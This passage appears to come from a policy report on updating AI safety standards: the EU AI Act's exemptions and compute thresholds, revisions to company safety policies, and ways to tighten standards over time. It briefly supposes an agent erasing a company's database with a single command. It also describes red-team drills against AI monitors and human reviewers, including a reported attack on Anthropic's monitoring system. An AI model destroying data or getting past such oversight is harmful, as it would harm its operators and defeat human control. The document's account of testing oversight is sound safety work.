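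Article 111(2) has the same two features, an exemption for old systems and a trigger based on changes to them. The findings on modifications are probably more useful for AI than those on exemptions. A power plant can run for fifty years, but customers may abandon a hiring system after five because newer ones are better, which would limit how long an exemption could matter. But developers change software far more often than utilities rebuild boilers, so a rule that discourages changes would affect many more decisions. For example, a provider might leave a known fault unfixed for years to avoid an expensive assessment.

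### Fairness to those who followed the old rules

There is a good case for some exemptions. A company that obeyed the law when it designed a product can reasonably object if the law later makes that product illegal. EU courts recognise legal certainty as a general principle, which means people should be able to know what the law requires of them and plan accordingly. Some AI requirements are also difficult to meet after the fact. For instance, the Act requires records of where training data came from. A developer that kept none in 2023 might have to train a new model from scratch, and a small company might close instead. Its customers would then lose a product that may never have harmed anyone.

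Exemptions also make strict laws easier to pass, because existing companies have less reason to fight them. Without its exemption for old plants, the Clean Air Act might have set weaker limits for new ones.

These arguments are strongest for systems that companies designed before they knew about the new requirements. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, more than three years before the new deadline for stand-alone systems. A company that designs a product in 2027 knows what the rules will be. The customer who buys one of Alder's unchanged copies in 2032 has not relied on the old law, and the applicants the software ranks had no say in the purchase.

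A deadline can protect companies from sudden change without exempting their systems indefinitely. The AI Act already gives systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, and developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The card industry exempted old payment terminals on the condition that owners check them again whenever someone found a new flaw. The Act has no similar condition for exempt systems in private use.

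### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers need a way to decide which AI models are powerful enough to regulate strictly. The EU and several US states have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute have usually been more capable.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report major incidents and protect the models from theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with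 annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature and governor | Usually on 1 January after the bill becomes law |
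| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The state legislature and governor | On the date set by the amending law |

The Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which the AI Act allows it to adopt without a new law. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and Council then each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three, as they confirmed in the Omnibus. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. By comparison, the Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which was fast for EU legislation.

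A threshold of this kind can miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about 27 months. The plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take from about 17 months to almost four years.

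DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows the effect. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used for each word fragment by the number of fragments in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later, DeepSeek used the model as the basis for R1, which rivalled one of OpenAI's best models on several mathematics and programming tests.

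Computing used after the initial training causes a related problem. The EU and California both count later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions once customers have it. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved more competition mathematics problems when it had longer to work on each one. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and then let it make a hundred attempts at every problem and select the best. This might make the model perform much better without changing its training compute.

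Cheaper and faster chips allow more companies to exceed a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer unusual. The threshold can therefore become too low to single out the most advanced models, even while it is too high to cover every dangerous one. Companies near the threshold have a reason to ask lawmakers to raise it, while people worried about efficient models have a reason to ask them to lower it.

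How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works best as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker doubted the same year that compute predicts risk well enough even for current policies. A filter that catches the newest and largest models may be enough if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. It is less useful if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because more efficient models will eventually acquire that ability with far less compute.

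The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results, its number of users and its ability to use tools. The Commission could have considered designating R1 under the current rules. California has no equivalent, so SB 53 doesn't cover a developer whose model stays below 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do.

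### What the review clauses require

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, including the compute threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the threshold. If it recommended a lower threshold on that date and lawmakers agreed during their 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the compute needed for the same performance would have fallen by almost two-thirds during that year. An urgent bill could take effect immediately, but it would need two-thirds of the votes in each house.

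The law also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any important changes, with reasons, within 30 days. This keeps the documents current, but a company can also use the review to weaken its framework.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly as new standards emerge. The Commission has planned a review at least every two years. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must also assess their own safety frameworks at least every twelve months.

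The code is easier to change than a harmonised standard because it has less legal force. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus cites this limited effect as a reason to remove the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, so there is one fewer procedure to repeat when the code changes. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign the first version. If the AI Office made the code much stricter, some existing signatories might leave and try to show compliance another way.

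Neither review clause makes an old requirement expire. If California's legislature ignores the department's report, the threshold stays at 10^26, and if the EU's review ends without agreement, the existing code remains in use. Officials who want a stricter rule still have to win support for it, so a company that prefers the old one only has to prevent a decision.

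## Should AI safety requirements be set early?

The trouble that TLS, MCP and the AI Act have had with old requirements gives committees a reason to wait before they write new ones. The argument for delay has three premises:

1. A requirement written for today's AI systems will be too weak for later ones.
2. Once companies, buyers and lawmakers rely on the requirement, it is hard to raise.
3. A weak standard can be worse than none, because it gives people false assurance and displaces stronger rules.

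The argument depends on all three. For example, if requirements were easy to raise, a committee could start with a weak one and strengthen it later.

### How fast do requirements fall behind?

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will grow about tenfold in 12 months and about a hundredfold in 24.

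Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts it at roughly four months. In January, METR (2026) gave a long-run figure of six to seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
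| 6.5 months | 3.6 times | 13 times | 46 times |

Roberts and Ziosi write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Even at the slowest rate in the table, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in 18 months.

METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid, but the measurements for individual models do not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one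 from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty.

Task length also doesn't measure risk. An agent can erase a company's database with one short command, while a translation that would take a person a month may be harmless. The risk depends on which tools and accounts the agent can use, how it tends to behave and what safeguards are in place. Ability also varies by type of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

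The time horizon's 50% success rate also matters, because a criminal who can keep retrying an attack may be content with a model that succeeds half the time, but a hospital could not rely on one. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The same time horizon could therefore overstate what a hospital can safely delegate and understate what a criminal can do.

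A tenfold rise in time horizons weakens some safety rules more than others. The rule that users must be able to restore deleted files for 30 days protects them about as well from a capable agent as from a clumsy one, as long as the agent cannot reach the backups. Rules tied to a particular level of ability are more likely to fail. In 2024, Anthropic tested its models' autonomy on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By November 2026, METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, so an eight-hour threshold would no longer single out the most advanced models.

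A standard can also become outdated because the technology changes in kind. Researchers had well-tested ways to reduce bias in systems that sort people or things into categories, and committees wrote standards with those systems in mind. Roberts and Ziosi question whether a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on bias suits language models, which produce text instead of categories.

### What happens when requirements are easy to change

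Standards become hard to raise mainly because other people depend on them and would have to pay to switch. Few people depend on company safety policies in this way, so these policies show what happens without that obstacle.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. It has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of the changes, which went in both directions:

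| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The interval between rounds of testing rose from three months to six | Weaker |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Stricter |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state | Weaker |
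| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate | Weaker |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic had to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports | Stricter |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports | Stricter |

ASL-3 is a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. The timing of version 2.2 is awkward because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied those protections. Anthropic called the revision minor. Perhaps no company can currently stop a skilled employee who works for a foreign government, but a shared standard would have been much harder to change a week before it took effect.

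The pause promise was more important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach with industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers secure their models against theft, even by leading states. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious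 research projects on security, a weaker commitment than achieving that level of protection.

However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also became looser in some ways and stricter in others between its first version, in December 2023, and its second, in April 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that the first version included a team effort to identify new categories of risk, a commitment they did not find in the second. The second version was stricter in calling for a separate report on the safeguards for each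 highly capable system. An internal advisory group reviews these reports, but OpenAI's leaders can still decide without the group.

Other companies weakened their policies through small changes in wording. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, so a promise to immediately notify law enforcement became a statement that it may do so. Google DeepMind's policy had defined one danger level partly by whether AI could double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The next version removed the doubling and the dates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained its rewrite at length. They also caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its published policy.

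It can be hard to tell whether a revision makes a requirement stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its threshold for automated AI research means doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. If capability would normally grow ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure, it would have to grow about 81-fold to meet the threshold. Anthropic regarded this as a clarification, but anyone who had thought the old wording referred to productivity would think the threshold had become harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to this threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

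So a requirement is not likely to become stricter just because it is easy to revise. The difficulty of changing a shared standard also makes it harder for a company to relax the standard when complying is inconvenient, and the argument for delay covers only the disadvantages of that difficulty.

A commitment that a company can drop also puts less pressure on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, explains that such policies were meant to make developers hurry, by giving a company a strong reason to build any protections it needed to train its next model safely. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, judges that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

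Since then, Anthropic has acted better than the weaker text might have led a reader to expect. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company met a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards almost three months early, although it set the goal and judged the result itself. In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No outsider could have required that pause, and Anthropic can end it at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which the company's chief executive announced the pause, also proposes principles for legislation.

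### When is a weak standard worse than none?

Suppose a weak standard would prevent 20 accidents a year and a strong one 80. Without the weak standard, the strong one would take effect in three years. Adopting the weak one now would prevent 60 accidents over those three years. But if suppliers then resisted the strong standard and delayed it, each year of delay would mean 60 more accidents (80 minus 20). Adopting the weak standard would therefore increase total accidents if it delayed the strong one by more than a year.

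More generally, if the weak standard prevents *w* accidents a year, the strong one prevents *s*, and the strong one would otherwise arrive after *T* years, the net number of accidents prevented is

*wT* − (*s* − *w*)*d*.

The result depends heavily on when the strong standard would arrive without the weak one. If it were ten years away, the weak standard could delay it by more than three years and still be worthwhile. If work on the weak standard brought the strong one forward, the delay *d* would be negative and there would be no conflict between them. But accidents may become more serious as AI improves. A year of protection lost later could then matter more than a year gained now, which favours waiting.

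False assurance reduces *w*. A buyer who sees a certificate may stop doing its own tests, and if those tests were better than the standard, *w* could be negative. A standard can also reassure people in places where it does not fit. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. An expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a system built to this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. An international certificate based on the rule could badly mislead a British employer.

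But people can be overconfident without any certificate. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that buyers would be cautious enough without a standard.

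Displacement is more worrying when a weak standard has legal force, as under the AI Act's presumption of conformity. Still, although TLS 1.0 stayed in use long after stronger versions existed, it is hard to argue that websites should have sent card numbers unencrypted until TLS 1.2 was ready.

### What happens during a delay

Companies keep building while a committee waits to set requirements. Users save permission rules, developers copy one another's defaults, and customers write contracts that depend on both. According to Trout and colleagues, three AI model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so those companies' choices can become common practice without anyone else agreeing to them.

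Insurers are settling some questions by default through their contracts. General cyber and liability policies currently cover most of the risk from AI agents, although insurers did not price them for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves businesses without cover for those losses.

Company safety policies can create an unwritten standard too. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge the risk of their own models partly against what competitors' models already make possible. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others can then treat the same danger as normal. A common minimum standard, even a modest one, would give developers a fixed point of comparison.

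Early standards also build the skills and institutions that later ones need. One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi estimated that a newcomer takes more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. A committee that waited for the technology to settle would still have to train its members and find auditors. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want a similar body to maintain standards for AI agents.

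Using a rule can reveal faults that nobody noticed while writing it. After a year of trying to comply with its first policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Its tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy described, and its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Experience with an early rule does not always lead to a stricter one, however, since Anthropic's response included longer intervals between tests and more flexibility.

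Waiting for experience has a drawback when that experience could be a catastrophe. Electrical fires were terrible but common, and investigators could learn from each one. Stelling and colleagues observe that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn gradually.

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

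Collingridge's dilemma supports part of the argument for delay, because a committee writing AI rules today may be worrying about the wrong problems. But if the committee waits to learn more, the technology becomes harder to change, and a late rule has to overcome years of established practice. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs of error. On this view, the timing of a requirement matters less than the consequences of getting it wrong.

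### Should formal bodies leave the frontier to others?

In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi of Oxford University proposed dividing the work by how settled an issue is. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, used fairness in language models as a case study, and considered three options.

New organisations could replace bodies such as ISO, as the IETF did for most internet standards. Roberts and Ziosi thought this would work less well for AI safety. Internet companies needed shared protocols to connect at all, whereas AI companies need outside pressure to adopt safety rules, and governments already recognise the formal bodies. The formal bodies could also use their fast-track procedures more often. These would still be slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny could make it easier for companies to get their own drafts approved.

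Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, where experts largely agree on good practice, and concentrate on processes and management. Faster organisations would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues. These organisations could include government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which develops tests for AI models. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test its model before release, and MLCommons would supply the test and keep it up to date.

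This would use each organisation for what it does well, but it would leave the newest dangers to bodies with less authority. The experts reported that companies seldom adopt even formal AI standards without encouragement from a law, a certificate or a customer. A formal standard could give an MLCommons test more authority by citing it, but the committee would have to choose between a dated and an undated reference, as lawmakers do.

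The faster organisations also work more closely with AI developers. This gives the organisations technical knowledge, but it may give developers more influence over the tests they have to pass. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that established companies can capture standards and shut out smaller competitors. Formal bodies have this problem too. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that some company representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five.

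It may also be hard to know when an issue is settled. Bias seemed a fairly mature subject until language models became common. Debates about fairness may also be a poor guide to catastrophic risks, since people disagree about what counts as fair, but nearly everyone agrees that AI models should not help make biological weapons. For weapons, the difficulty is more often measuring what a model can do and sharing the results without helping an attacker.

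### Frequent revision or abstract wording

A committee that starts early can either write a precise requirement and revise it often, or write a general one that will last. "An agent MUST pass all 200 tests in this list" is easy to check but will soon be too easy to pass. "A developer MUST show that its agent is unlikely to cause serious harm" may never need updating, but two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

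Trout and colleagues favour detailed, maintained standards, with rapid auditing and revision. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI changes so fast that those records soon stop being useful. Insurers could instead use current test results and charge less for an agent that passed a recent audit, which would encourage developers to keep up with each revision of the standards.

Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers or for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in this arrangement. Insurers also have the most reason to prevent losses they would have to pay for, so a standard designed around insurance claims could neglect dangers that ordinary insurance will not cover. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that these include the largest dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control, which will need special institutions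 and government support.

Frequent revision would be demanding even for ordinary risks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would still grow about tenfold between annual editions of a standard. Quarterly editions would reduce that growth to about 1.8 times, but auditors and small companies might not be able to keep up. Civil society groups with five hours a week would find it harder to follow every draft, and each new edition would give companies another chance to ask for a weaker rule.

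Abstract wording avoids some of the work of updating requirements. Anthropic, for example, recommends that developers across the industry "make a strong argument" that their models will not make certain catastrophes significantly more likely. This requirement can become stricter without being reworded, because a strong argument about a more capable model needs better evidence.

That works only if somebody independent decides whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the assessments. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company policies, and all scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. They also note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published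 policy. The fines give companies some reason to follow their policies, but also a reason to write policies that are hard to violate.

Disclosure requirements avoid part of this choice because they set no minimum score that could become outdated as AI systems improve. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label that records a system's bias, energy use and sources of training data, and they leave governments to decide what results are acceptable. They compare the label to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that US government purchasing rules helped to make standard. A committee could introduce such a label without knowing how capable later models will be, but it would still have to decide what to include. A label covering only the three subjects that Wasi and colleagues chose would not show a buyer whether a model can break into computers.

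## Writing AI safety standards that can be tightened

A committee that chooses precise requirements will have to revise them often, and it can write the first version to make revision easier. Internet engineers have several techniques for this, and researchers have recently proposed AI versions of most of them.

### Separating the stable parts from the changeable ones

Housley advises designers to list the required encryption algorithms in a companion document that the main protocol refers to. The IETF can then replace an ageing algorithm without revising the protocol. Housley also wants the list to stay short and to be updated before its algorithms become too weak to rely on.

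The main document should state what will never change. *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC* (Thomson, 2021) fixes a handful of features for all versions of QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying internet traffic, including the position of the version number and the format in which a system lists the versions it supports. Almost everything else may change. The document also lists false conclusions that people might draw from watching version 1, a sensible precaution after middlebox makers had treated TLS's familiar fields as permanent.

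An AI safety standard could keep its definitions and incident-reporting format fixed, and put thresholds and test scores in the companion document. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends thresholds that lawmakers can readily update "to avoid ossification". *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, lets servers adopt stricter default rules within a version if existing clients can still work safely. Clients should expect the list of permitted tools to change, so a server can withdraw a dangerous tool without waiting for a new version.

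Copying the numbers into other documents can undermine this arrangement. In March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certification authorities set rules for website certificates, cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200. Its separate guidelines for one type of certificate still gave the old figure (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). The stricter limit applied anyway, but anyone who read only those guidelines would have got the limit wrong. Contracts and laws that cite an AI standard should therefore refer to the companion document without repeating its numbers.

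A committee could also make the wrong parts of a standard permanent. If its permanent definitions assume that every agent works for one human user, they will fit badly when agents take orders from other agents. A committee that can easily tighten a companion document can also easily weaken it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the changes, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the material ones, though this figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

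Zhu recommends that every revision come with a list of what changed. A committee could go further and require a larger majority to weaken a requirement than to strengthen it.

### Increases with dates

The certificate limit will keep falling. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set all the steps at once, and Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, gives the dates:

| Certificate issued | Maximum life |
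|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Of the 30 certificate issuers that voted, 25 supported the ballot and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. The CA/Browser Forum acknowledged that it could not foresee every effect, so it gave nearly four years' notice of the last step and left room to change the plan.

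Developers learn more from a schedule than from a SHOULD+ label, which has no date. A schedule also lets a standard tighten when the people who set it disagree. The limit will drop to 47 days even if the Forum's members agree on nothing further, whereas California's compute threshold will stay the same if the legislature cannot agree on a new one.

One abstainer, the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, thought the last step was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that sites unable to automate renewal might stop using encryption. An AI developer could likewise drop a voluntary certificate if the next step looked too expensive.

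Schedules work well for numerical requirements that should clearly move in one direction, such as the months between audits or the days a developer keeps an agent's records. They work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because nobody knows in 2026 what a model will be able to do in 2029. A date chosen now could fall years before the danger appears or long after.

### Increases triggered by capability

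A requirement can instead take effect when models reach a certain level of capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work this way, with stronger security and deployment controls above each threshold. It criticizes them for providing little detail on which customers may use the more capable models. Google DeepMind has also committed to updating its policy at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the policy is no longer adequate (quoted by Stelling and colleagues).

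*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows an idea from banking, where regulators can make banks hold more capital during a boom and less afterwards. The paper proposes an index of how fast the leading developers' models are improving. Requirements would tighten when the index surged and relax in calmer periods. The paper opposes fixed thresholds, arguing that developers can time or design their releases to stay just below them.

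The second half of the comparison is weak. A bank needs its spare capital in a downturn, but a model that can break into computers keeps that ability when AI progress slows. Regulators could reasonably require less frequent testing during a slowdown, but the safeguards should depend on what models can already do.

Any trigger also needs a trustworthy measurement, and developers usually run the tests themselves. A committee can limit this problem by adding a date, so that a requirement applies when a model passes the threshold or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. A developer that underestimated its model would then delay the requirement only until that date.

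### Certificates that expire

An auditor who finds that a product no longer qualifies for its certificate can revoke it, but revocation works only if everybody who relies on the certificate finds out. The CA/Browser Forum has always required issuers to revoke website certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, and admits that they do not consistently do so. Browsers also have trouble checking for revocations quickly and reliably. By contrast, the expiry date is in the certificate itself, so a browser can enforce it without checking another source.

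*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems that regulators could suspend or revoke, for instance after raising a threshold. Insurers and operators would consult a public log, so the proposal has some of the same problems as revocation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) would have governance documents expire as well. Each document would name a date and certain events after which it needs revalidation, and the person responsible for starting the process. The idea comes from aviation, where a company that changes its certified software tools has to show that they do not need requalification.

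*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would make a certificate fade instead of ending on one day. An agent's effective score would be

*R* × e^(−*λt*),

where *R* is its score when certified, *t* is the time since then and *λ* sets the rate of decline. Suppose the score halves every six months and an agent needs 0.6 to make payments. If it starts at 0.8, it loses that permission after about two and a half months. The paper describes the decline as slow at first and faster later, but the formula does the opposite: this agent loses 0.4 in the first six months and 0.2 in the next six. A fixed expiry date would be easier for a bank to check and for a small developer to plan around.

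Making certificates expire tightens a standard only if holders must meet the current version to renew. Trout and colleagues compare two AI standards that are updated at very different rates. ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years. AIUC-1, which the lead author's employer maintains, has a new version and a new round of tests every quarter.

Expiry dates also work only if somebody refuses expired certificates. Browsers do this for websites on every connection. A bank or an app marketplace could do it for an agent's certificate, but an agent that only edits files on its owner's computer would keep running because nobody would check its certificate.

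### Counting old versions

A committee can set better deadlines if it knows how many old systems are still in use. Housley cites a feature of encrypted email that lets programs exchange lists of the algorithms they support. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest tracking the ages of the models behind deployed agents and the percentage of agents certified against robust standards.

A standard could require certified developers to publish every quarter how many active deployments they have under each version. Totals would be enough, so developers would not have to reveal their customers' names. But a version number does not show whether a safeguard is switched on. A user of an up-to-date agent may have saved a rule that approves everything, so the count should include such settings where the developer can see them.

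### Drills as a counterpart to greasing

Greasing keeps TLS software tolerant of unknown values by sending it meaningless ones. The nearest counterpart for a human safeguard is an unannounced drill, in which a tester plants a harmless imitation of a dangerous action among an agent's real requests and records whether anyone stops it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws to test how AI companies oversee their own agents. Regulators would learn what share of the flaws got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiner knows in advance. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents'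 activity inside the leading companies. Apollo has tested some companies' automated monitors with planted flaws, but the companies have published no comparable test of their human reviewers.

Outsiders would need good access to run the drills. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but prefer a continuous presence.

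A drill can reveal problems that a checklist would miss. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives the presence of a stop button as an example of a checklist item. An auditor can confirm that the button exists without learning whether anyone would press it in time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer has no practical chance to exercise judgment. It recommends checking whether reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority to overrule the AI.

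Showing that a safeguard works takes many drills. If reviewers stop all of 20 planted actions, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. About 300 drills without a miss would lower that limit to 1%. The planted actions must also look real but be harmless, so a tester might use a payment to a dummy account. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even then, drills probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

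### Shorter deadlines in an emergency

Sometimes people have to stop using a feature before its replacement is ready. Housley's example is an encryption method so broken that an amateur can defeat it with a downloaded program. MCP's maintainers can shorten the usual twelve months' notice to as little as ninety days in such cases.

People need practice to follow an emergency rule, as the 24-hour revocation rule shows. The CA/Browser Forum wants 47-day certificates partly because frequent renewal encourages website owners to automate it, and owners with automated renewal can also replace a certificate quickly in a crisis.

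Emergency powers should probably allow a standard to be tightened but not loosened. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a controller that can automatically tighten the limits on a running agent or stop it if necessary, but can never relax those limits. A standards body could similarly let a small panel tighten a requirement at short notice and leave any loosening to the full committee. The panel's orders should lapse unless the committee confirms them, because an order prompted by a false alarm could shut down useful systems.

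A standards body cannot enforce such an order. Pistillo and colleagues mention two American bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give cabinet secretaries emergency authority over AI.

### Human approval in three versions

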